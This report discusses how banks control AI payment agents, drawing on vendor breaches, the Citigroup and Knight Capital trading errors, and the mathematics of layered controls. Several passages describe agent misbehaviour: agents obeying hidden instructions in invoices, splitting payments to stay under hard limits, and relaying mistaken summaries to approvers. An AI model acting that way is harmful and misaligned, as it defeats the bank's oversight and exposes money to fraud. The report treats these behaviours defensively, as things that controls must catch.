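The identity company Okta was also a target, but the stolen token didn't work there because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. A bank can do the same by having its payment system accept the agent's token only from the vendor's known addresses. This wouldn't stop an attacker working from inside the vendor's systems, so the limits on amounts and accounts still matter.

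### SitusAMC, November 2025

SitusAMC, which handles mortgage and property-loan work for banks and other lenders, discovered on 12 November 2025 that someone had taken data from its systems. The data included accounting records and legal agreements relating to its clients, and perhaps information about the clients' customers. The New York Times reported that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Morgan Stanley were among the banks that SitusAMC alerted. The FBI said it had found no operational impact on banking services.

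These banks have some of the largest vendor-risk teams anywhere, and US supervisors examine how they manage suppliers. The breach is therefore a hard test of due diligence, but we can't learn much from it because SitusAMC's public statement didn't explain how the attackers got in. A good inspection might have found an old, unpatched server, but it would not have caught attackers tricking an employee the week before the breach. No AI agent seems to have been involved.

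The banks could have known in advance what SitusAMC held and for how long. A breach can't expose a loan file that the vendor deleted when the work ended, so a deletion date gives a bank some protection even if all the vendor's other answers turn out to be wrong. The payments agent's vendor has no obvious need to keep invoices for more than a few months after payment.

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

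Vercel hosts websites and applications for software developers. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems through Context.ai, a start-up whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google work account, used it to get into Vercel's systems, and read some customers' settings, where developers often store passwords and keys. Vercel gives extra protection to settings that customers mark as sensitive, and said it had no evidence that the attacker had read those.

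Context.ai said that Vercel was not one of its customers. A Vercel employee had signed up for its consumer product with a work account and granted it broad access. Vercel would not have sent Context.ai a questionnaire, because its purchasing process had no supplier to check. Australia's supervisor found the same habit in financial firms.

A company can prevent this with an administrator setting that stops staff from connecting outside applications to their work accounts without approval. Employees then have to ask for the tool, which gives the company a chance to do due diligence.

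| Breach | What due diligence could have revealed | What it could not have revealed | What would have limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Drift held tokens with broad access | Intruders were already in Salesloft's code repositories | Narrower tokens that work only from known addresses |
| SitusAMC | Which client data it held, and for how long | Unknown, as the way in is not public | Earlier deletion of data |
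| Vercel | Nothing, unless Vercel had known about the tool | The attacker's presence at Context.ai | Blocking unapproved connections |

The verdicts are interpretations. The measures in the last column do not depend on the supplier being honest or competent, except for earlier deletion, which requires the supplier to follow the contract.

### Whether questionnaires and ratings predict breaches

Security ratings are meant to replace the vendor's own answers with outside measurements. A ratings company scans a supplier's public-facing systems for problems such as outdated software and condenses the results into a score. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tested how well such data can forecast incidents. Its model used 258 measurements of each organisation's network. It identified 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged 10%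 of the others.

Even a model this accurate could be wrong in most of its warnings, because most suppliers don't have a breach in a given year. Suppose a bank has 1,000 suppliers and 2% of them will have a breach this year. The model would flag 18 of those 20 and also 98 of the other 980, so only about 16% of its warnings would be right. The bank could use the warnings to decide which suppliers to inspect first, but they wouldn't justify dropping all 116. Choi and Johnson found in 2021 that US hospitals with low ratings were more likely to suffer data breaches, which supports the same use.

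The evidence on questionnaires is thinner. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker that also sells advice on cyber risk, compared companies' answers to its security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that reported hardening their systems (switching off unneeded features and tightening settings) were about 5.6 times less likely to have an incident, so answers can be informative. But vendors' answers to banks may be less reliable, because a flattering answer may win a contract, whereas a company that misleads its insurer may lose its cover.

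No published study seems to have tested whether vendors' answers to banks' due diligence questions predict breaches at those vendors. A single bank with 200 suppliers and a 2% annual breach rate would see about four breaches a year, far too few to tell which of several hundred questions mattered. A group of banks that pooled their vendors' answers for a few years could find out, and could probably drop most of the questions.

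### An agent that changes after approval

Even a perfect assessment describes the agent only as it was on the day of the assessment. A bank's credit-scoring model changes when the bank retrains it, but "agentic systems change when anyone in the supply chain changes anything," according to ZioSec. The AI laboratory can update the model, the vendor can edit the instructions it gives the model, and a connector can gain a new function, all without any action by the bank.

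A small edit to the vendor's instructions can remove a safeguard. Suppose they include the sentence "Treat bank details in emails as unverified," and a programmer deletes it because the agent has been asking clerks too many questions. The agent gets faster and customers are pleased, but the cleaning company's false invoice now goes through without a query. The vendor's SOC 2 report would be just as clean, because the programmer followed the procedure for changes.

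If the vendor edits the agent's instructions every week, the AI lab updates the model every two months, and three connectors each change monthly, the agent changes 94 times a year. An annual review would examine only one of those versions.

ZioSec recommends revalidating an agent after any change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions, and running automated attacks between validations. It sells such tests, so it benefits from this advice, but the reasoning is sound. A clause requiring vendors to give notice of changes is cheaper, and the banks in the FSB's case study use such clauses. They also check vendors' release notes for AI features they haven't approved. Both measures depend on the vendor deciding that a change is worth reporting, and it might not report deleting one sentence from the agent's instructions.

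The bank can detect many changes itself by sending the agent the same test invoices every night. Suppose 50 of them contain hidden instructions and the approved version obeys about three (6%). An alarm set to go off at eight or more would do so by mistake about once in 100 nights. If an update raised the rate to 20%, an increase close to the gap between two of the models in FinVault's payments test, the alarm would catch it on the first night about 81% of the time. The contract also has to require the vendor to provide a test connection that runs the same version as the live agent.

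The bank also needs to decide how it will respond to an alarm. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* recommends planning for a dependency that changes behaviour after an update. For important services, it mentions manual fallbacks and set thresholds for pausing the agent. In the meantime, the limits in the bank's own payment system keep working, whatever the vendor has changed.

### Who should have to act

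In April 2025, four months before the Drift thefts, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He warned that modern login tokens let outside services connect directly to a firm's internal systems, and gave the example of an AI calendar tool with access to corporate email. Opet asked suppliers to put security ahead of new features and to show continuously that their controls work, instead of relying on annual compliance checks. He also disclosed that the bank had cut off some compromised suppliers after incidents in the previous three years.

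In its response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase proposed that policymakers set expectations for suppliers to maintain minimum controls and share enough information with customers. It argued that this would speed up safe adoption and make practice more consistent.

GFMA similarly says that suppliers know far more about their systems than banks do, and that banks may lack the bargaining power to get better contract terms, especially as they come to depend on a few AI providers. It would like suppliers to use standard disclosures and promptly report material changes to their models. But it warns the FSB against turning sound practices into prescriptive expectations for banks. It also wants expectations about exit plans to be realistic, and argues that authorities should treat dependence on a few providers as a risk to the whole financial system instead of leaving each firm to manage it.

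JPMorgan Chase supports many of the trade associations' comments and, like them, opposes overly prescriptive technical rules. Both want firmer duties for suppliers and flexibility for banks, which is in banks' interest.

The case for putting duties on suppliers is still the stronger one. Only the vendor knows whether it has edited the agent's instructions, and only the AI laboratory knows exactly how a new model differs from the old one. If each of 500 banks has to negotiate for that information separately, the small ones won't get it. The objection to prescriptive rules is a good one when a rule names a technology, since a required format for model cards could be out of date within a year. It is much weaker against a duty to give notice before a change or soon after a breach, because that duty doesn't depend on how the agent works.

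GFMA is also right that a bank can't control risks deep in its supply chain, and it favours agreements that divide responsibility between suppliers and the firms that use them. But a bank can refuse to give a vendor a payment token, or limit what the token permits, without having to negotiate. Duties on suppliers would add to that protection but couldn't replace it. A duty to report breaches wouldn't have helped Drift's customers in the spring of 2025, because Drift hadn't yet noticed the breach.

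## Bank and broker errors that human checks did not stop

When an approval gate fails badly, a court or regulator may publish details a firm would normally keep private, including what each person saw and did. Three well-documented failures happened at Citigroup and a fourth at the US broker Knight Capital. People or software following fixed rules caused all four, so these cases can't show how an AI agent would behave, but they do show what approvers, warnings and automatic limits each stopped.

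### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also mistakenly sent them about $894 million of its own money, repaying the rest of the loan three years early.

Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. That day some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay all the lenders the interest due so far. According to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the easiest and perhaps the only way to process this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Flexcube would then pay the principal to the lenders by default unless staff correctly redirected it to a "wash account"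 inside the bank.

The bank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review the transaction. A maker entered it, a checker verified it, and an approver, in this case a senior manager in Delaware, made the final check. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor.

The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that Flexcube's manual required the maker to direct three fields, "PRINCIPAL", "FRONT" and "FUND", to an internal account to keep the principal in the bank. The maker had set only "PRINCIPAL". The law firm Lowenstein describes the screen as showing that setting, and anyone reading that line would think the principal was staying in the bank.

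All three people believed that the one field was enough, so the maker filled it in. The checker saw that it matched the instruction to send the principal to the wash account and emailed the approver that the principal was set to go there. The approver replied that it looked good. All three compared the transaction with what they expected to see, but they shared the same wrong idea of how Flexcube worked, so a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it too.

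Before choosing whether to continue, the checker saw one more warning in Flexcube, that funds would leave the bank. Some money was supposed to leave, so the same warning would have appeared for a correct payment. The warning didn't include the amount, which would have been much more useful, because the $902 million about to leave was more than 100 times the interest due.

An automatic check could have caught this error even if no one understood the three fields. Revlon had sent the bank only enough money for the interest, so software that compared money coming in with money going out would have found an $894 million gap. A bank could check the payments agent in a similar way, by comparing each day's payments with the amounts outstanding on the corresponding purchase orders.

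### The fight to recover the money

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Banking Dive reported that some investment managers returned about $385 million on the lenders' behalf, but ten refused. In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep the money. He relied on a New York rule that can protect a creditor who is repaid a genuine debt by mistake and doesn't know about the mistake.

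The appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022 because the managers had notice of the mistake and the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. The managers had reason to be suspicious, since investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. Nine of the ten managers had authorised a lawsuit, filed about 20 hours after the transfer, alleging that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion.

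In December 2022, the ten managers agreed to return the remaining $504 million and Furman dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*. The recovery took 28 months, even though the bank knew who had the money and could sue them in New York. A criminal who received $8,400 for the cleaning company's invoice would be much harder to find.

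The mistake also led regulators to impose consent orders, binding agreements that required Citigroup to fix specified problems in its risk management and controls. The orders are still in force six years later. PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) reported in October that the bank hoped to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 and persuade regulators to lift the orders.

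### What a third check caught in 2024

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The mistaken credit was more than 30 times the bank's total assets, so almost any automatic limit on the amount would have stopped it.

Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, traced the error to a rarely used back-up screen. Four payments totalling $280, for an account in Brazil, had triggered a sanctions check in mid-March. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand. The screen's amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error.

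A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later. No money had left the bank, and Lake (2025) quoted Citigroup as saying that neither the bank nor the client was affected.

The extra check worked here, but the first two employees were looking at a form with a confusing amount field, while the third was looking at balances, where $81 trillion is hard to miss. The check may therefore have helped more by using different evidence than by adding another person. If the error had been a credit of $2,800 instead of $280, the balances would probably have looked normal.

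The check also came after the entry was made, which was good enough because the entry was between two of the bank's own accounts and could be reversed. Citigroup said its controls would have stopped any money from leaving, but the incident didn't test that. If a payments agent sends money to an outside account, a criminal may have moved it on long before anyone checks the balances 90 minutes later.

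Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 in 2023, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers told Gandel and Franklin that so many large near misses were unusual. Banks don't have to report near misses, so there is no comprehensive public count to compare with Citigroup's. Nobody outside the bank can calculate how often a second or third check works, because they would need to know how many errors the first check caught.

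### Seven hundred and eleven warnings in London

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened almost minute by minute, and it is the best record of hard blocks and soft warnings being applied to the same error.

The trader was selling a basket, a group of shares traded together. The tool for working out the basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system, which had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

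The trader checked the total before continuing, but used a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8.56 a.m. the system displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks and large investment firms. A warning at the bottom of the list concerned the size of the whole basket, but because of the missing price feed it showed only that the system couldn't find the value.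 The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose to override them.

A final confirmation box then showed the correct value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Displaying the amount clearly would have helped in the Revlon case, but it did not prevent this error.

| Stage | Orders stopped, out of 349 | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
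| Hard blocks on individual shares | 58 | $248 billion |
| Soft warnings | 0 | $0 |
| Final confirmation box | 0 | $0 |
| Rejection by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | The rest | Everything left after $1.4 billion of sales |

The hard blocks stopped 56% of the order by value, and the soft warnings stopped none of it. This is strong evidence against this pop-up but weaker evidence against soft warnings in general, because a well-designed warning might stop small mistakes every week without a regulator ever writing about it. The seven rejections were also partly luck, since they resulted from missing data and markets closed for the holiday.

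The trading system's algorithm also limited the damage by splitting each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. It sold about $100 million a minute for just under 14 minutes, which left time to cancel most of the order. Even so, a major index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Limits that were missing or too loose

One more hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have prevented Citigroup's error in London. The bank's equivalent desk in New York had limited basket value since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft warning at $100 million. Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block in London eleven days after the error.

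Even $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A hard block has to allow the largest legitimate order, so it can stop an enormous mistake but still let through a smaller one that does harm. The soft warning at $100 million was much closer to the intended amount and would have been the better control if the trader had read it and the price feed had been working.

Citigroup's hard block in London was set at $2 billion for each individual share. Orders in the basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of the basket could pass even though it was more than 7,600 times too large. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later.

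Another control suspended trading in a share when its price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. The control suspended only eight of the orders. The same mistake appears on a smaller scale in section 1, where someone raises a payment limit in December and never lowers it.

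The PRA also found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders elsewhere in the firm changed a limit in another system about 985 times without the required approval, including 31 increases. They didn't know they needed approval, and the system evidently didn't block the changes, so this was a failure of permissions as well as training.

The bank's internal auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders in the region had good reason to override soft blocks, including in the system used in the 2022 error. Three months later, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that turned out to reflect a real software fault, and explained that such pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The bank's own records therefore showed the habituation described in section 4 a year and a half before the $444 billion order.

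The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a discount for settling.

### Alerts that went to the wrong people, or to nobody

Two teams in London should have noticed the order once it was in the market. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't escalate them. It was busy answering clients' questions about why the market was falling, and didn't at first connect the fall with its own firm.

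The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the error in a different system, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares when the trader expected the opposite. As with the $81 trillion credit, people could spot the error from the resulting position rather than from the form.

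Switching off a control can also switch off its alerts. In January 2021 the same Citigroup business switched off some duplicate checks, and a software bug switched off several others, including one that blocked repeated orders. In May one client's order generated 1,066,493 smaller ones, at about 600 a second. The disabled control couldn't alert the monitoring team, and the stock exchange noticed the problem first.

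People at Knight Capital had even more warning. The firm, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the loss to old code on one server.

1. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
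2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting which had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.
4. When trading opened on 1 August, orders that reached that server switched on Power Peg. It kept sending new orders because it no longer knew when to stop. From 212 customer orders, the router made four million trades.

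Starting at about 8 a.m., Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. The market opened at 9.30, so staff had time to investigate. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff could see the unwanted shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't stop the router. Knight had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

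If the loss had built up evenly, it would have grown by about $10 million a minute. A limit that stopped the router after five minutes would have saved about $410 million, even if nobody understood what had gone wrong. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. That check would have cost less than a limit on total exposure, which protects against faults nobody has thought of, but it would have protected Knight only from a missed server.

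Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when it failed to keep its test and live environments separate. After a weekend test, one of its desks accidentally kept using the test data to quote prices when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the particular fault but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### The US market access rule

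The law already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to stop several kinds of order before it reaches the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset limit on credit or capital
- orders outside set limits on price or size, whether individually or over a short period
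- orders that appear to be duplicates

The most important part of the rule is when the checks happen. Knight's main monitoring tool measured positions after trades had happened, so it could only show staff a loss that was already under way. The SEC found that Knight also needed a control just before its router sent orders out. Earlier checks had examined the customers' orders, which were fine, but the router created the bad orders after those checks.

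Brokers must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. This requirement did little good at Knight, where compliance staff listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, rather than that its controls complied, and nobody noticed the drafting error. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), a small sum compared with its trading loss.

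UK rules also require trading firms to have suitable limits and to prevent erroneous orders, and Citigroup's London business broke them. These legal duties are worth having, but they leave the firm to choose most of the numbers, which can be as high as the $2 billion limit on each share.

The market access rule would cover an AI agent that trades shares through such a broker, because the rule applies to orders regardless of who or what decides on them. It doesn't cover an agent that pays suppliers, but a bank can still copy the rule's design for that agent. The daily cap, rate limit and unique payment reference in section 2 correspond closely to the rule's limits on total exposure, bursts of orders and duplicates.

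### What carries over to agents

Automatic limits carry over best to AI agents because they work regardless of what caused the error. A $4 billion basket limit would stop a $444 billion order from an agent just as it would stop the trader's. Comparing the money coming in with the money going out would also catch errors from either. These checks need to be built into the system that carries out the instruction, because an agent may connect to it directly, as PocketOS's agent did, and never open the screen where a person would see a warning.

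Unclear screens could also mislead AI agents, though in a slightly different way. Unlike the trader, an agent could read all 711 warnings in seconds. But it could also misread a field labelled "PRINCIPAL", and would then pass its misunderstanding to the approver in a confident summary. The Revlon approver received an accurate account of what the checker believed, but that account did not reveal the mistake.

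Only some agents act too fast for a person to interrupt. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while the payments agent proposes one payment a minute, which leaves a person time to step in if the rate limit from section 2 is in place. In its statement on the Citigroup fine, the FCA told firms to make sure their controls suit the speed and complexity of their markets. For an agent, the relevant speed is the fastest rate the connected systems would accept.

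The size of these errors, however, makes size limits look like more complete protection than they would be against fraud. Citibank paid out more than 100 times the right amount, the London order was more than 7,600 times too large, and the $81 trillion credit was about 290 billion times too large. Size limits are ideal for catching errors like these. But the cleaning company's $8,400 invoice has the right amount and the wrong account, so it would pass every size limit that Citigroup added in 2022.

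People and agents may also respond differently to a hard block. A trader whose $444 billion order is blocked will probably look for a typing mistake, but an agent trying to finish the task might split the order into smaller ones that stay under the limit, as with the split payments in section 2. The market access rule's limits on total exposure are therefore more important for agents than limits on single orders.

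Knight's Power Peg code was fixed in form and would have failed the same way every time, so one good test in 2005 could have exposed the fault. But a payments agent can pass a test and later make a mistake because a supplier worded an invoice differently. A bank should still test the agent, but a passed test is a weaker reason to relax the agent's limits than it would have been for Knight's router.

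## How controls fail together and what layering gains

Each of the four controls has let something through in the cases so far, so regulators and banks recommend using several at once. The FSB's June draft calls this "defence-in-depth", meaning that if an attacker gets through one layer, the remaining layers should still work. The evidence supports the claim that no single control is enough for an agent that moves money. Whether several are enough depends on how often they all miss the same payment.

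### Which control acts on which failure

The table shows how each of the four controls would perform against five ways the payments agent can go wrong. The verdicts are interpretations, based on the assumption that the bank has set up each control competently.

| Failure | Permissions | Environment separation | Vendor due diligence | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | Limit what a hijacked agent can do | Blocks unlisted destinations only | May lead the bank to a more resistant model | Stops the payment if the clerk checks the account independently |
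| Misread goal | Rule out actions outside the task | Tests may reveal it | Little effect | Stops the payment if the clerk knows what the manager meant |
| Stolen credential | Limit what the thief can do | Stops it if the token works only from known addresses | May reveal careless storage | Works only if the payment system enforces it |
| Supplier compromise | Limit what the vendor's token can do | Little effect if the attacker works from the vendor's systems | Makes it less likely | Works only if the payment system enforces it |
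| Reviewer error | Hard limits still hold | No effect | No effect | Fails, unless another person checks different evidence |

Permissions act on every row, but they only limit the damage. They don't stop the $8,400 payment to the criminal's account, because the agent is allowed to make it. At an approval gate, a clerk can judge that particular payment, but the gate does not protect against the clerk's own mistakes. A bank that counts four controls may therefore have only one that still works when the clerk is wrong.

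Permissions are also poorly suited to controlling sequences of actions. The payments agent may read one supplier's confidential prices and may email another supplier, but it shouldn't include those prices in the email. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that no access restriction can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. The bank could forbid either action entirely, but then the agent couldn't do its job.

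### How often two controls miss the same payment

Suppose 20 bad payments reach the bank's controls. An automatic rule misses a share $p = 0.2$ of them, and a clerk misses a share $q = 0.4$. Both check every payment, and either can stop it, so the bank loses money only when both miss the same payment.

If the misses are independent, the clerk is no more likely to miss a payment because the rule missed it. The joint miss rate is then $pq = 0.08$, and 1.6 of the 20 payments get through on average. But $p$ and $q$ alone don't determine the joint rate. They only confine it to a range:

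$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(p,\, q)$$

The upper limit holds because the two controls can't both miss more payments than the better one misses alone. The lower limit is above zero only for poor controls. If one missed 70% of payments and the other 60%, at least 30% would get past both. In the example, the share missed by both could range from 0 to 0.2, or from no payments to four. If it is four, the clerk misses everything the rule misses and so catches nothing extra. At $8,400 per payment, the bank's loss could range from zero to $33,600.

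Adding a control doesn't lower the worst case unless the new control is better than all the others. If the controls failed independently, a third one that missed 30% would reduce the expected number of payments getting through to about 0.5, but the worst case would still be four.

A bank can measure the overlap directly. The joint miss rate equals $p$ multiplied by the clerk's miss rate on payments that the rule missed. To estimate the clerk's rate on those payments, the bank has to plant test invoices that get past the rule. Ordinary test invoices would give $q$ instead, and using $q$ could make the combination look much safer than it is.

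Controls can miss the same bad payments even if neither control affects the other, because some payments are harder for any control to catch. Suppose ten of the 20 bad payments are simple errors, such as a misread decimal point, and ten are careful forgeries. The clerk misses one error and seven forgeries. The rule misses four payments, and the number that get past both controls depends on which four those are.

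| The rule's four misses | Errors both miss | Forgeries both miss | Payments lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forgeries | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| All errors | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The figures are averages and assume independence within each kind of payment. The rule misses 20% and the clerk 40% in both rows, yet the bank loses seven times as many payments in one as in the other. A bank choosing a second control should therefore care less about that control's average performance than about how well it catches the payments the first one misses.

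### When the clerk sees only flagged payments

If both controls are to examine every payment, the clerk has to review nearly all of the agent's 10,000 monthly proposals, which takes about 500 hours. Most banks would prefer to let the rule release ordinary payments and send only suspicious ones to the clerk, as Singapore's SAFR framework does. This saves much of that time, but it changes the calculation because the clerk no longer checks the payments that the rule releases.

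Now the four bad payments that the rule misses go out without review. The rule sends the other 16 to the clerk, who wrongly releases 40% of them, or 6.4. The bank loses 10.4 of the 20 payments, compared with 1.6 when both controls have to pass each payment. In general, the miss rate is $p + (1-p)q$, because a bad payment gets through if either control makes a mistake.

That is probably too pessimistic. If the rule also flags 1% of genuine payments, the clerk has about 116 to review, of which 16 are bad, and bad payments are easier to spot when they are that common. If the clerk phoned the suppliers and missed only 10%, the bank would lose 5.6 payments. The reviews would take about six hours a month instead of 500. This may well be a worthwhile trade-off, but the bank shouldn't describe it as two layers. It can recover some of the protection by making the clearest cases hard blocks that the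 clerk can't release.

### What makes controls fail together

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several controls at once. For the payments agent, the most likely cause is probably that the controls rely on the same evidence. Suppose a criminal persuades someone at the bank to change the cleaning company's details in the supplier record, and sends a false invoice a week later. The payment system and the clerk both check the account against that record and find a match. A second clerk would find the same match. Phoning the company on its old number would expose the fraud, because the criminal doesn't control that source of evidence.

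Controls can also share an administrator. One account may be able to change the payment limit, the list of approvers and the log. Someone who steals that account's password can raise the limit, approve the payment and delete the record. The FSB's draft describes a scenario from a British industry group's library in which a criminal uses AI to get around a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts. With two invented employees, one criminal could satisfy a rule that two people must approve each payment. To prevent this, a bank can have different administrators create users and change limits, and send logs to a system that neither can edit.

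Buying the agent and its monitor from the same supplier creates another shared cause of failure. A breach or faulty update at that supplier can affect both, and an outage can disable the monitor while the agent is behaving oddly. The bank has to decide beforehand whether to hold payments when the monitor is down. If payments continue, anyone who can crash the monitor can also get around it. An attack that works against a popular monitor works against all its customers. GFMA lists correlated model failures during market stress among the possible risks to the wider financial system.

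The last cause is that one control can weaken another. A clerk who knows that a filter has already checked the payments may check them less carefully. Suppose the filter misses a share $p$ of bad payments and the clerk's miss rate rises from $q$ to $q'$. The bank is worse off than with the clerk alone if $pq'$ exceeds $q$. The danger is greatest when the filter is weak but has a name that reassures the clerk. If the filter misses 70% and the clerk used to miss 40%, the bank is worse off once the clerk's miss rate passes 57%. If the filter misses only 20%, the bank is still better off even if the clerk now misses every bad payment.

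### What engineers found about redundancy

Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades before banks had AI agents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged the cables of several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

Engineers often estimate such risks with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from causes that affect both components. If each fails with probability $p$, both fail with a probability of roughly

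$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and two controls that each miss 20% of bad payments, both miss 5.2%, not far above the 4% expected if they failed independently. If each control misses only 1%, both miss about 0.11%, which is 11 times the independent figure. Shared causes therefore matter more as the controls get better. The model's main weakness is that $\beta$ is hard to estimate. Shared failures are rare, so engineers often have to borrow the value from other equipment, and nobody has a reliable one for a payments clerk and a rule engine.

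Software engineers hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, by running 27 versions written separately from the same specification on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Although they worked separately, the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, as happens with the forgeries in the example above.

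Supporters of using several versions criticised the experiment, partly because the programmers were students. Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions could still beat one good version. By the published failure counts, a majority vote among three versions chosen at random would fail about 19 times less often than a single average version. That is a large gain from layering, but far smaller than the roughly 640-fold improvement that independent failures would have given. The theorists Littlewood and Miller had shown in 1989 that deliberately different methods can fail together even less often than independent ones would, if each handles well the cases the other handles badly. This favours pairing a fixed rule with a phone call over pairing two clerks or two models.

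Other critics doubt that adding safeguards is always worthwhile. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices make systems more complex and so create new ways to fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan, writing in 2004 about guards at nuclear sites, added that people may shirk when they expect others to catch a problem, and that an organisation may take more risks because it feels protected. A bank takes such a risk if it raises the agent's payment limit after installing a monitor.

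GFMA makes a practical version of Perrow's point. It supports layered controls but warns that dividing a large bank's network into many small segments can cause outages and leave gaps where legitimate traffic has to pass. Banks would have to pay for the segmentation, so they have a reason to stress its drawbacks, but both problems are real.

### The case for more human approval

The FSB's final guidance asks for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. The best argument for this is that a person can use evidence nobody thought to include in a rule. For example, a clerk who phones a cleaning company might learn that it closed last month. A person also has the authority to put things right and can answer to a customer who has lost money.

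Under the FSB's draft, human reviewers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and a firm should reward the quality of their decisions. The draft also distinguishes between approving every decision, stepping in only when something looks wrong, and setting the agent's limits without reviewing individual actions. As The Asian Banker points out, the draft favours setting limits for highly autonomous agents, because reviewing each decision doesn't scale. But it still calls for a person to approve agents' larger financial transactions.

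One of the draft's case studies suggests that people should review an agent's rules rather than individual transactions. A large international bank has an agent that proposes rules for detecting fraud, using systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day. No team could check that many signals, but the bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live. According to The Asian Banker, the agent helped write or update 75% of the bank's card fraud rules and helped reduce fraud losses by more than a fifth compared with the same six months a year earlier. The bank didn't compare this with a version without approval, so the analysts' contribution is unknown. Still, reviewing rules is a much better use of analysts' time than reviewing transactions, because one careful review of a rule covers millions of later transactions.

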